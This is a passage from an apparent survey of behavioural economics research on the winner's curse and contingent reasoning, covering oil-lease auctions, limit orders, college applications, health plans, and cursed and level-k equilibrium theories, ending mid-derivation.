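Frequent losses do not prove that anyone made a mistake. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, quotes a complaint that most books sold to publishers at auction fail to earn back the author's advance, and he notes that this could happen without a winner's curse if a few books sell extremely well. A publisher who pays $100,000 for each of ten books, then gets back $40,000 on each of nine and $1 million on the tenth, loses money on nine books but makes $360,000 overall.

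The table grades four kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on the failure to condition on a hypothetical event.

| Choice | Event to imagine | Bearing on the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bids for oil leases | The company wins | Indirect, and mostly against a complete failure |
| Investors' limit orders | The order fills | Weak, because the losses have other good explanations |
| College applications | The first choice rejects the applicant | Most direct, but from experiments |
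| Health insurance | No single event | Loose |

### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil industry. The magazine AAPG Explorer traces the term to *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations* (1971), an article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They argued that companies bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned less than they intended. In a passage that Thaler quotes, they wrote that since 1950 the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union".

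They also pointed to how widely bids differed. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts. These gaps show that companies disagreed greatly about what the tracts were worth, so winning should have been very bad news about a tract's value. But the winners may still have allowed for this, because companies with very different estimates would make very different bids even if all of them were suitably cautious.

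Later researchers disagreed about whether the companies had lost money. Thaler describes two studies of much the same leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) examined 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, using a discount rate of 12.5% a year. Only 22% of the leases were profitable. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) discounted real revenues at 5% and found that the companies would have made a profit even if the real price of oil had never risen.

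Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau then asked whether each company could have done better by raising or lowering all its bids by the same percentage while its rivals' bids stayed fixed. Of 18 companies and groups of companies, 12 should have bid less. The median bidder's best policy was to bid 68% of what it actually bid, and Texaco's was to bid 15%. The researchers concluded that some companies may have overvalued the tracts, failed to anticipate the winner's curse fully, or both, but they could not distinguish between these explanations from profits alone.

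Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, came closer to an answer. They studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970. Companies could survey these tracts before the auction but could not drill, so each had its own rough estimate of a tract's value. The researchers calculated each tract's actual value from its production up to 1991, minus royalties and drilling costs, and compared it with the bids of the 12 largest bidders.

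The first test uses the number of potential rivals. Winning against more rivals is worse news about a tract's value, so companies that ignored this should have earned much less on tracts with more potential rivals. The table gives averages in 1982 dollars. The last row is the difference between the average value of all tracts on which a large company made a given bid and the average value of those it won with that bid.

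| | Up to six potential bidders | Seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | $2.8 million | $8.5 million |
| Value of the tract | $8.0 million | $12.1 million |
| Bad news from winning | $2.7 million | $6.1 million |

Winning was a worse sign of a tract's value when there were more rivals. The companies still made money on both kinds of tract, about $5.2 million per tract with fewer rivals and $3.6 million with more, and Hendricks and colleagues found no significant difference between these profits.

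A second test asks whether the companies allowed for the right amount of bad news. Let G be the chance that the highest rival bid is below a company's bid b, and let g be the rate at which that chance grows as the company bids more. An extra dollar is wasted with probability G, because the company would have won anyway. It also adds g to the chance of winning, and each tract gained in this way brings a profit of v − b, where v is the average value of a tract when the highest rival bid is also b. At the best bid the cost and the gain are equal, so

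v = b + G/g.

For example, suppose that a bid of $5 million wins 40% of the time and that each extra million raises that chance by 10 percentage points. Then G/g is $4 million, and the bid makes sense only if a tract is worth $9 million on average when a rival has bid the same amount. A company that overlooked what winning implies would replace v with the average value of all the tracts on which it would bid $5 million, whether it won them or not.

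The data were inconsistent with this second kind of bidding for both groups of tracts. On the more competitive tracts, the correct formula fitted well for bids between about $500,000 and $10 million. On the less competitive ones, large bids made sense only if the tracts were worth more than they turned out to be, so Hendricks and colleagues conclude that the companies overestimated those tracts. Companies that allowed for only some of the bad news could have made similar bids, so some of the earlier ambiguity remains. Texaco was again the exception among the large companies, since it bid more than its tracts were worth on average even before allowing for the bad news.

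These tests assume that the tracts had a common value. Hendricks and colleagues defend this assumption by calculating what the bids would imply if each company had its own private value. Profits would then have been around $20 million per tract, which they consider implausible because preparing a bid cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warn that correct bids might appear to break the formula if the companies could see differences between tracts that the researchers could not.

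Two other studies suggest that companies took account of the winner's curse. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* compares two regions and finds that companies bid less when they faced more rivals if the value of the tracts was very uncertain, but not in a sale where they already had experience and owned related tracts. The pattern is suggestive, though bids can also fall with more competition when values are private. In *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (2003), Hendricks, Porter and Tan show that fear of the winner's curse can lead companies not to bid at all, which a naive bidder would have no reason to do.

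The evidence suggests that large oil companies did not completely fail to condition on winning, but it reveals little about how their staff reasoned. Capen told AAPG Explorer that he and his colleagues simulated auctions on a computer and could predict reasonably well how many leases they would buy and how much they would spend. Somebody who runs such a simulation doesn't need to imagine winning, because the program picks out the auctions that the company wins. Other companies may have found by trial and error that they had to bid far below their estimates, much as the building contractors in the previous section relied on rules of thumb. They could not have learned this from the 1971 article, because the last sale in the data took place in December 1970.

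### Limit orders that fill on bad news

Individual investors have no department to simulate their trades. Suppose a stock trades at $50 and an investor leaves an order to buy at $49.90. The company then reports poor earnings, which make the stock worth $48. Her open order is now stale, meaning that the news has made its price out of date. Faster traders sell to her at $49.90 before she can cancel. If the news had been good, the price would have risen and her order would not have filled.

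Linnainmaa (2010), in *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?*, examined the trading records of every individual investor in Finland. As a group, they lost money around earnings announcements, bought when prices were falling and sold when prices were rising, and did poorly after they traded. He found that their use of limit orders explained much of this. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Mabry's *Here's Your Hot, Steaming, Jumbo Platter of Research* (2006), orders that filled in the first two minutes after an announcement lost an average of 2.5% that day, and institutions made large profits by trading against them.

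These results confirm that a fill is often bad news, as it was for the trader with the losing limit order, but they do not show that investors overlook this. Linnainmaa argues that the patterns arise mechanically, because a buy limit order fills when the price falls. An investor who correctly worked out what a fill implies, and still considered the order worthwhile, would have the same kind of trading record.

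Many limit orders are probably worthwhile. Anand, Samadi and colleagues (2024), in *Retail Limit Orders*, studied more than 27 million orders that clients of 19 American brokers placed in May 2020. Limit orders cost about 0.1% less than orders that traded at once at the best available price, and those placed furthest from the market price saved about 0.22%. These figures include the cost of orders that never filled, assuming that the investor then traded at the new market price. The average limit order stayed open for about ten minutes, so most had little time to become stale.

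This comparison suits an investor who has already decided to trade. If she would otherwise have paid $50.05 for the stock at once, the order at $49.90 saved her 15 cents, even though the stock then fell to $48, because she would have suffered the fall either way. If she would otherwise not have bought, the order cost her $1.90. The trader in the earlier example was in this second position, and lower trading costs cannot show whether such traders place too many orders. *Correlated Trading and Returns* (Dorn, Huberman and Sengmueller, 2008) provides some more direct reassurance. When clients of a German broker placed similar limit orders, the orders predicted later returns in a way consistent with investors being compensated for waiting.

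Newer research also complicates the link between limit orders and poor trades. In *Retail Investors' Contrarian Behavior Around News, Attention, and the Momentum Effect*, Luo, Ravina and colleagues used a large panel of American brokerage accounts and found that investors traded against the direction of large earnings surprises. Stale limit orders were present in these accounts but did not explain the pattern. The researchers think that investors are slow to change their beliefs or wrongly expect a run of good or bad results to reverse. An investor with either belief would buy after bad news deliberately, not because she had failed to consider what it would mean for her limit order to be filled.

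An investor's choice of order can itself reflect habit. Linnainmaa found that limit orders can create the appearance of a disposition effect, the tendency to sell stocks that have gained and hold those that have lost, because an order to sell above the current price fills only after the price rises. De Winne, Luong and Palan (2022), in *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, used an experiment and the records of thousands of investors to show that the disposition effect and order choice influence each other. *Investor Behavior at the 52 Week High* reports that individuals also place limit orders to sell at a stock's highest price of the past year, which they treat as a reference point. If such an order turns out badly, the investor may have chosen a poor price out of this habit, rather than by failing to consider what a fill would reveal.

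A broker could run a better test with price alerts. Some clients would place ordinary limit orders to buy at $49.90. Others would choose the same price, receive a message when the stock reached it, and then decide whether to buy. If many of the second group refused, that would suggest a failure of contingent thinking. The broker would have to show them no new headlines and hold the price while they decided, because otherwise new information or a different price could explain the refusals. The laboratory market with limit orders met these conditions, so it is much better evidence than any of the trading records.

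### Choosing a second college

College applicants face a cleaner version of the problem. An applicant's second choice matters only if the first choice rejects them, and if both colleges look at the same exam results, that rejection makes admission to the second less likely too. In *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2024) report three experiments on this problem in which participants earned money for good applications. Niederle and Vespa describe one of the scenarios in detail.

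A place at college A pays $10, at B $5 and at C $2.50. The applicant lists two of the three before learning her score on a test, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. A admits anyone who scores at least 50, B anyone who scores at least 45, and C everyone. A is the obvious first choice, so she has to decide whether to put B or C second.

| Score | Chance | A, then B | A, then C |
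|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 99 | 50% | $10 | $10 |
| 45 to 49 | 5% | $5 | $2.50 |
| 0 to 44 | 45% | $0 | $2.50 |
| Average payoff | | $5.25 | $6.25 |

College B admits 55% of all applicants but only 10% of those whom A rejects, because just five of the 50 failing scores are high enough. An applicant who uses 55% for both groups values the list with B at

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × $5 = $6.38,

which makes it look slightly better than the list with C. The error changes her estimate by more than a dollar and reverses her choice.

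About half the participants put B second. A taste for risk is unlikely to explain this. The two lists pay the same if A admits the applicant, so B is the better second choice only for someone who values winning $5 at least ten times as much as winning $2.50. Participants also preferred the safer list when the experimenters presented both as lotteries. As with the lotteries in the company problem, participants then no longer had to do the calculation or think about rejection.

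In another treatment, applicants drew a separate score for each college, and the thresholds stayed the same. Rejection by A therefore gave no information about the chance of admission to B, and the mistaken figure of $6.38 became correct. Niederle and Vespa report that most participants did not change their lists. In an early summary, Rees-Jones and colleagues report that people tended to apply optimally when the colleges decided independently, but left out attractive safe options when the colleges used a common ranking. People who always treat the decisions as independent would produce this pattern.

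The two treatments contain different information, so they are not strategically equivalent. They show that people neglect the link between the colleges' decisions but not why. Rees-Jones and colleagues write the value of any list as

chance that the first college admits × value of that college + chance that it rejects × value of the remaining list given the rejection.

In the model, a neglectful applicant values the rest of her list without considering that she would need it only if the schools ranked above had rejected her. She therefore never undervalues a sensible list, and often overvalues it.

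Niederle and Vespa point out that an applicant might leave those words out for different reasons. She might believe the colleges decide independently, for instance because she imagines a separate exam for each. She might know that they use the same score but be unable to calculate the 10%. Or she might know this and be able to calculate the 10% if asked, but never think about being rejected when she chooses her second college. Only the last is a failure of contingent thinking. To check the second explanation, they suggest asking participants which scores a person rejected by A could have.

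The right advice depends on why applicants make the mistake. An applicant who thinks the decisions are independent should be told that both colleges use the same exam. One who never considers rejection should be told that her second choice counts only if her first choice rejects her, and that she should imagine that rejection before picking her second choice. Rees-Jones and colleagues tried the second kind of help and, by Niederle and Vespa's account, found it somewhat useful. This suggests that some applicants had failed to consider rejection, and that others had a different problem or needed stronger help.

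In a stronger test, the experimenter would tell participants that A had rejected them, then ask them to choose between B and C. People who switched to C would show that they can work out what rejection implies. Bó and Hakimov (2020), whom Niederle and Vespa cite, found a related result with deferred acceptance, a common procedure for assigning students to schools. Participants reported their preferences more truthfully when they applied in steps than when they submitted a complete list in advance. That experiment supports the general idea, but its participants only had to report their preferences truthfully and didn't need to infer anything about their admission chances.

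The college example is the closest of the four cases to the voting and trading experiments, because rejection by the first choice both makes the second choice matter and carries the information that people miss. Its connection with real admissions is weaker. Rees-Jones and colleagues were inspired by the United Kingdom, where many applicants end up without an offer from any college on their list. Some may have made this mistake, but others may have expected better exam results, or preferred to wait a year and reapply rather than attend a college they did not like. Admissions records would look much the same in each case.

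### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

People who choose health insurance also have to think about events that may not happen, such as an operation or a year of good health. Suppose an employer offers two plans. One costs $2,000 a year and has a deductible of $750, the amount the employee must pay towards medical bills before the insurance covers the rest. The other costs $1,000 and has a deductible of $1,500.

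| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, low deductible | Total cost, high deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $2,750 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | $2,750 | $2,500 |

The low-deductible plan is dominated because employees would pay an extra $1,000 to save at most $750, leaving them at least $250 worse off whatever happens. Such menus are common in the United States. Niederle and Vespa cite Liu and Sydnor (2022), who found that about half the firms in their data offered a high-deductible plan that dominated every other plan. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) found that most employees at one large firm chose a dominated plan.

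Bhargava and colleagues studied the mistake in an experiment with online workers. When the plans were presented in the ordinary way, 48% chose a dominated plan. Only 18% did so when the experimenters helped them work out what each plan would cost someone who was very healthy, moderately healthy or unhealthy. Niederle and Vespa suggest that participants without this help had trouble keeping all the possible states of health in mind and calculating the cost in each, much like buyers in the company problem.

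The insurance example is only loosely comparable to the company problem. A buyer who thinks only about the valuable company will offer too much, but an employee who thinks about any single row of the table will still choose the right plan, so considering too few cases cannot explain why an employee would choose the wrong one. She must have compared the plans without working out the total cost in any case, perhaps because she did not understand what a deductible is or assumed that a more expensive plan must be better.

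An employee choosing insurance also does not need to infer anything from falling ill, unlike a bidder, who needs to learn from winning. The help in the experiment both directed people to particular states of health and assisted with the sums, so the fall from 48% to 18% combines the two effects. A treatment that asked people to imagine a healthy year and an unhealthy one, but left the sums to them, would show how much of the improvement comes from thinking about the cases.

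## Mistaken beliefs about others as an explanation

The trader with the losing limit order might be reasoning well from the false belief that sellers offer good and worthless assets equally often. Several well-known theories explain the winner's curse and similar losses this way. In them, people choose the best action given their beliefs but misjudge how other people's actions depend on what those people know.

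### Cursed equilibrium

In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) assume that players know how often the others take each action but underestimate how closely those actions depend on the others' private information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the error. A χ-cursed player believes that with probability χ the others take each action at its average rate regardless of their information, and that with probability 1 − χ they act as they really do. In a cursed equilibrium, every player chooses the best action given such beliefs. This is ordinary equilibrium if χ = 0, while if χ = 1 players are fully cursed and infer nothing from what others do.

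For values in between, a player's belief after an action is a mixture:

believed chance = (1 − χ) × correct chance given the action + χ × chance before the action.

In the limit-order example, the asset is worth 33.3 on average if the order fills and 50 before anyone knows whether it will. A χ-cursed trader therefore values a filled order at

33.3 × (1 − χ) + 50 × χ,

and places the order at 40 if χ is above 0.4. A trader who lowers the estimate only to 45 has a χ of 0.7, so the theory can describe people who adjust too little as well as people who do not adjust at all.

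Cursed players make no mistakes when other people's information doesn't affect their own payoffs. This fits Levin, Peck and Ivanov's finding of no difference between clock and sealed-bid auctions with private values. Cursedness also differs from overconfidence, because even a buyer with no private information to overrate can make the mistake. In Eyster and Rabin's example, a buyer can have a car for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worth nothing or $3,000 to her, and the seller, who knows which, would keep a good one. She agrees to buy if her χ is above two thirds.

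Eyster and Rabin suggest one way people could come to hold such beliefs. Bidders who study past auctions may see every bid but never learn the other bidders' estimates or what the object turned out to be worth. They would then know how people bid, but not how bids depend on information. Their main argument for the theory, however, is that it fits data. Any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than ordinary equilibrium in all the experiments they analysed, except for one condition in one experiment. They found no direct support for the theory in the small juries of Guarnaschelli and colleagues, but they did find support in the larger ones.

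### Grouping situations and guessing how others think

Philippe Jehiel proposed a related theory, analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in 2005. In this theory, players sort the situations in which others act into groups called analogy classes. They know the average behaviour in each class and respond as if others behaved that way in every situation in the class. Suppose our trader puts sellers of good and worthless assets in the same class. The trader knows that three quarters of orders fill and expects this rate for both kinds of asset, which is the fully cursed belief.

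Jehiel's original version covered games with several stages but no private information. Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, extended it to two-player games with private information, where one way of grouping situations into classes gives exactly the fully cursed equilibrium. *The partially cursed and the analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2009) shows that partly cursed behaviour also corresponds to a version of Jehiel's theory. The predictions depend on the classes, which the researcher usually has to choose. Jehiel's (2026) survey, *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, combines the two settings in a single definition and leaves the question of how people form their classes to future work.

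*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) explains the winner's curse by a different mistake, using level-k theory. A level-0 bidder bids at random between the lowest and highest possible values of the object, whatever their signal. A level-1 bidder believes that everybody else is at level 0 and bids as well as possible against them, a level-2 bidder does the same against level 1, and so on. Beating somebody who bids at random reveals nothing about the object's value, so a level-1 bidder is right, given this belief, to ignore what winning implies. Unlike a cursed bidder, a level-1 bidder is also wrong about how high the others tend to bid.

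### An auction for the higher of two signals

Two bidders each receive a private signal that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. The object's value to both bidders is the higher of the two signals. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

In the symmetric equilibrium, people bid their own signals. The object is worth at least that much, and a winner's own bid does not affect the price, so bidding less can only make a bidder miss the chance to buy the object for less than it is worth. Bidding more does not help if the rival never bids below their own signal. For example, if a bidder with a signal of 4 bids 6 instead of 4, the result changes only if the rival bids between 4 and 6. The rival's signal is then no higher than the rival's bid, which sets the price, so the object is worth no more than the price.

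A fully cursed bidder with a signal of 4 thinks that winning reveals nothing about the rival's signal. There is a 40% chance that it is lower, which makes the object worth 4, and a 60% chance that it is higher, which makes the object worth 7 on average. The bidder bids the overall average:

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.8.

A half-cursed bidder bids 4.9, halfway between 4 and the fully cursed bid of 5.8. A level-1 bidder also bids 5.8, because she assumes her rival bids at random, and a fully cursed bidder likewise treats the rival's bid as unrelated to the rival's signal.

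| Signal | Equilibrium bid | Half-cursed bid | Fully cursed or level-1 bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If both bidders are fully cursed, neither bids less than 5. A bidder who wins with a signal of 4 therefore pays at least 5 for an object worth 4.

### Bidding against oneself

*Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* (Ivanov, Levin and Niederle, 2010) tests whether wrong beliefs cause the overbidding, using a version of this auction with whole-number signals. Each participant bid once with each of the 11 possible signals, against a different random opponent each time and without any feedback. Participants could bid up to a million points.

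Participants then played 11 more auctions against a computer that copied their own earlier bids. For example, if the computer drew a signal of 3, it bid whatever the participant had bid with a 3. All participants knew this, and one group could also see a list of their earlier bids.

If a participant who bid above her signal every time in the first part overbids again, she wins extra auctions only when the computer's bid is above her signal. That bid is also above the computer's signal, because it is one of her own overbids from the first part, so she pays more than the object is worth. If she overbid in the first part only because of wrong beliefs about other people, she should now lower her bids.

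In another treatment, the rules did not let anyone bid below their signal. Cursed and level-1 bidders overbid because they think rivals sometimes bid below their signals. Cursed equilibrium does not strictly apply when the permitted bids depend on private information, but Ivanov and colleagues argue that any explanation based on beliefs should still predict less overbidding in this treatment.

A person counted as an overbidder if at least six of their 11 bids were more than a quarter of a point above the signal but no higher than 10.

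| | Earlier bids not shown | Earlier bids shown | No bids below the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 | 26 |
| Overbidders against other people | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| Of these, still overbidders against themselves | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Of these, mostly bid their signal or less against themselves | 6 | 4 | 3 |

More than half of the overbidders in each treatment kept overbidding against themselves, and Ivanov and colleagues found no sign that these people lowered their bids. Only 15% to 23% of their second-part bids were best responses to their own earlier bids. In the first treatment, this cost them an average of 5.6 points, or about $2.80.

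The ban on low bids did not reduce overbidding either. Bids above the signal but no higher than 10 made up 60.5% of all bids under the ban and 42.8% without it. Some of this increase is automatic, since people who would have bid low had to do something else. But the average size of these bids was almost the same in both cases.

The theories also have trouble explaining the bids of many of the other participants. In the first treatment, 31% of people bid either clearly below their signal or above 10 in most auctions. Such bids are never better than bidding the signal or 10, respectively, whatever the rival does, and are sometimes worse.

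Ivanov and colleagues conclude that beliefs probably do not drive the winner's curse, at least among people new to the auction, but they note three ways the cursed formula could still describe the bids. People might follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding the object's average value given their signal. They might overlook the link between bids and signals even when the bids are their own. Or they might know about the link but learn too little from winning. None of these is much like the original idea of a sensible person with wrong beliefs about strangers, since these participants had chosen the computer's bids themselves.

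Moser likewise favors explanations based on hypothetical thinking over those based on beliefs, citing his experiment in which bidders learned whether they were winning. His evidence is weaker on this point, because the information led some of them to bid worse.

### Two replies

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, object that Ivanov and colleagues misused the theories and that some of the data are compatible with them. For example, they argue that level-k theory does not apply to bidding against a computer with fixed bids, because the theory is about games and this is a decision for one person. That is true of the levels themselves, but the theory also assumes that people respond well to whatever they believe, and someone who can do that should be able to respond well to a bidding rule they know.

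Costa-Gomes and Shimoji's other main criticism is of how participants were sorted. Under a broader definition of an overbidder, the overbidders clearly overbid against themselves with only four of the 11 signals. This criticism is stronger because bidders lose very little by overbidding when the signal is high. In the supplement to their comment, Costa-Gomes and Shimoji calculate that a fully cursed bidder in the experiment would bid about 5.9 with a signal of 4 and 8.3 with a signal of 8. A bidder who repeats these bids against themselves loses about half a point on average with the signal of 4, but only about a hundredth of a point with the signal of 8. A person who still overbids with an 8 may not have bothered to change their bid.

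In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) base their reply on this weakness in the incentives. In a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it costs them. Overbidding in this auction can cost nothing. If the rival bids their signal, somebody with a signal of 4 can safely bid a million, because the price will be the rival's signal and the object is always worth at least that much. People who are only slightly careless might therefore overbid often.

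Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology, who could see their earlier bids. Only 12 of these students' 1,012 bids were above 10, whereas 27% of participants in the comparable treatments of the original experiment had bid 100 or more at least once. But the Caltech students did not lower their bids when playing against themselves either. Their median bid was 5.1 in the first part and 6.0 in the second.

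Noisy choice can explain why bids did not fall. People who bid wildly at first probably pay little attention to payoffs and will keep bidding wildly. People who bid their signals at first can bid as high as they like against their own earlier bids without losing money, so some of their bids may rise. Camerer and colleagues estimated how strongly each student responded to payoffs in the first part and used the estimates to predict bids in the second. For 36 of the 46 students, the prediction was much better than one that assumed nearly perfect responses to their own earlier bids. The same was true of most participants in the original experiment.

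Adding cursed beliefs to the noise produced a small but statistically significant improvement in fit. For the Caltech students, the estimate of χ was 0.1 or 0.2, depending on whether the model let people differ in how carefully they responded to payoffs. For the original participants, it was 0.5. A noisy version of level-k theory fitted about as well as the cursed version.

Both sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Camerer and colleagues find that every theory they tested fails badly if it assumes people always respond perfectly to their beliefs, so the claim that people reason correctly from wrong beliefs does not fully explain behavior in this auction. Cursed beliefs may still be part of the explanation, but their estimated importance is modest and differs between two groups of students who faced the same rules.

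The noise also measures how weakly people respond to payoffs more than it explains why. Camerer and colleagues themselves say that a weak response could reflect low skill, carelessness or confusion. Someone who never considers what winning implies would look unresponsive too. Niederle and Vespa similarly think the original experiment leaves room for a failure of contingent thinking. A participant may know exactly how the computer bids and still not ask what its signal must be if she wins.

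Niederle and Vespa add that this auction is unusual, and that cursed equilibrium and level-k theory may work better in ordinary common-value auctions. The defence based on noise may also apply less well outside this auction. In most of the sealed-bid experiments, winners pay their own bids, so overbidding loses money even against a rival who bids perfectly, and flat payoffs do not explain it well.

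### Why seeing the event makes no difference in these theories

In their original form, all three theories predict the same behaviour whether people have to imagine an informative event or can see it. Cursed equilibrium treats each player as choosing a complete plan. Placing a limit order at 40 and planning to accept any offer at 40 are the same plan, so the theory makes the same prediction for both. A fully cursed trader who receives an offer thinks that owners of good and worthless assets are equally likely to make one, so the trader still values the asset at 50 and accepts.

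Analogy-based expectation equilibrium has the same problem. Cohen and Li explain that players in this theory average others' behaviour over a whole class of situations, using the probabilities from before the game began, so seeing an action does not change the average. Cohen and Li show the problem in both theories with a small trading game that two people can play simultaneously or in turn. Level-1 players believe that others act at random, so they learn nothing from an action, whether they see it or only suppose it.

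The experiment with the jar and two computers shows how badly this prediction can fail. A split between the computers proves that the ball is blue, even if only three of the ten balls in the jar are. We can treat the computers as players who know its colour. A χ-cursed voter then thinks that the chance of blue after a split is

(1 − χ) × 1 + χ × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7χ,

and votes Red if χ is above 0.71. The same voter would also vote Red after seeing the split. Yet most participants voted correctly when they could see the computers' votes, and most of the same people then gave the wrong advice for a blind vote. To describe them, χ would have to be low for most people while the votes were visible and rise above 0.71 as soon as they were hidden. The computers' rule was on the screen throughout, so participants had little reason to hold a wrong belief about it.

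Noisy choice could produce some difference between the two versions, because mistakes reduce payoffs less in a blind vote. But it cannot explain why the same people gave good recommendations for a hypothetical split, where mistakes had an equally small effect on payoffs.

Eyster and Rabin saw this limitation in 2005. Cohen and Li quote their view that "observing actions seems likely to induce more strategic sophistication", which would make players less cursed when they move in turn than when they move at the same time. Researchers could fit the voting results by using a smaller χ whenever people can see others' actions. However, Eyster and Rabin also proposed to judge their theory by whether a single χ for each person explains that person's choices in different games, so researchers who change χ whenever an event becomes visible would need to explain why.

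## An equilibrium theory that separates observed from hypothetical events

In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, players draw the right conclusions from actions they have observed, and neglect how others' actions depend on what they know only when they have not observed those actions. The theory itself includes this distinction, so nobody has to change χ by hand.

### A trading game with three states

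Cohen and Li explain the idea with a game from Eyster and Rabin. Two traders each accept or decline a trade, which goes ahead only if both accept. There are three equally likely states.

| State | First trader's payoff from trade | Second trader's payoff from trade | First trader knows | Second trader knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
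| 3 | −3 | 3 | It is 3 | It is 2 or 3 |

The first trader should accept in states 1 and 2 and decline in state 3. The second trader should decline in state 1. The only hard choice is the second trader's when the state is 2 or 3. If the first trader accepts, the state must be 2, where the second trader loses 1 by trading. The second trader should therefore decline, and standard theory predicts no trade.

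Suppose the two decide at the same time and the second trader is fully cursed. She knows that states 2 and 3 are equally likely and that the first trader accepts half the time, but she treats these facts as unrelated. She therefore expects accepting to earn

½ × (½ × (−1) + ½ × 3) = ½.

She accepts, and the traders trade in state 2. In fact, she loses ½ on average by accepting, because she loses 1 in state 2 and nothing happens in state 3.

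If the first trader instead moves first, the second trader decides only after seeing the first accept. In Cohen and Li's theory, she works out that the state is 2 and declines. The original theory still predicts trade, because her plan is the same in both versions of the game.

In a third version, a player picks the state instead of chance. This player earns the same whatever happens and picks each state a third of the time. Nothing has changed for the traders, but the original theory now predicts no trade, because its players neglect only how actions depend on information determined by chance. Here the information comes from another player's choice. Eyster and Rabin themselves thought this distinction was psychologically wrong. Cohen and Li's theory treats both kinds of information alike.

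| Can trade occur? | Traders move together | First trader moves first | Traders move together, a player replaces chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | No | No | No |
| Cursed equilibrium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium | Yes | No | Yes |

### How players form their beliefs

The theory applies to any game and starts from each player's information sets, each of which contains all the points the player cannot tell apart when choosing. Cohen and Li merge these sets into the largest groups possible, called coarse sets. All the points in a coarse set must offer the same player the same actions, and merging must not make players forget their own earlier actions. The first trader's two information sets, "1 or 2" and "3", form one coarse set because he can accept or decline in both.

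Each player then responds as if the others act with the same probabilities everywhere in a coarse set. These probabilities match the others' actual behaviour, averaged over the cases that fit what the player has observed:

believed chance of an action = its actual chance, given that play reaches both the player's information set and the other player's coarse set.

Cohen and Li call such beliefs cursed-plausible. Cohen and Li never merge chance's moves, so players also have correct beliefs about the state, given what they have observed. Before the second trader has seen anything, the formula assigns probability one-half to the first trader accepting and one-half to state 2. After she sees an acceptance, both probabilities are 1.

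Analogy-based expectation equilibrium gives a different result even if its analogy classes are these same coarse sets. It uses averages from before the game, when the first trader has a two-thirds chance of accepting, so the second trader learns nothing from seeing the first accept. She values the trade at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 and accepts.

The formula does not determine beliefs when play never reaches the relevant point. If the first trader moves first and always declines, the second trader never gets to choose, so the first trader could believe anything about what she would do. Cohen and Li solve this by supposing that everybody takes every available action with at least a tiny probability (a "tremble"), calculating the beliefs, and letting the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. If the second trader would decline in state 1 and accept otherwise, a first trader who knows the state is 1 or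 2 must then expect her to accept half the time. A sequential cursed equilibrium combines beliefs of this kind with choices that are best given those beliefs. Cohen and Li prove that every finite game has at least one.

Cohen and Li also suggest how people might come to act this way. A player might consult records of past games, looking only at those that reached the same point. With ten other players who each have three actions, a record of every combination needs 59,049 entries, but separate records for each player need only 30 in total. The player keeps the simpler records and consults new ones at each decision. Cohen and Li regard this as a shortcut for complex situations, and do not think players would defend the beliefs behind it if questioned. This makes their theory easier to reconcile with the voting experiment, where the computers' rules were on the screen.

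### Joining a club and resigning

In this theory, players can make a plan and then abandon it. Cohen and Li's example is named after Groucho Marx, who reportedly resigned from a club because he did not want to belong to one that would accept him.

Groucho can apply to a club that has a one-third chance of being bad for him and is otherwise good. Membership gives him a payoff of −2 if the club is bad and 2 if it is good. The club will accept him only if it is bad. If accepted, he can confirm his membership or resign for a payoff of −1.

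A fully cursed Groucho knows that he has a one-third chance of being accepted but thinks this has nothing to do with the quality of the club. He expects applying to earn

⅓ × (⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 2) = 2/9,

so he applies, planning to confirm. When the club accepts him, he realises that it is bad and resigns. Applying costs him ⅓ on average, and he would have done better to stay at home.

The theory predicts that Groucho would make the same mistake again if another club of unknown quality then invited applications. Cohen and Li admit that a real person might learn from the first club, and say it is an empirical question how far such learning extends. It did not extend far in the voting experiment, where most people who had learned what a visible split meant still gave the wrong advice for a blind vote.

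### Partly cursed players

Cohen and Li also allow for partial cursedness. A player gives weight χ to the cursed beliefs and 1 − χ to the correct ones. When the traders move together, the second trader expects accepting to earn

χ × ½ + (1 − χ) × (−½) = χ − ½,

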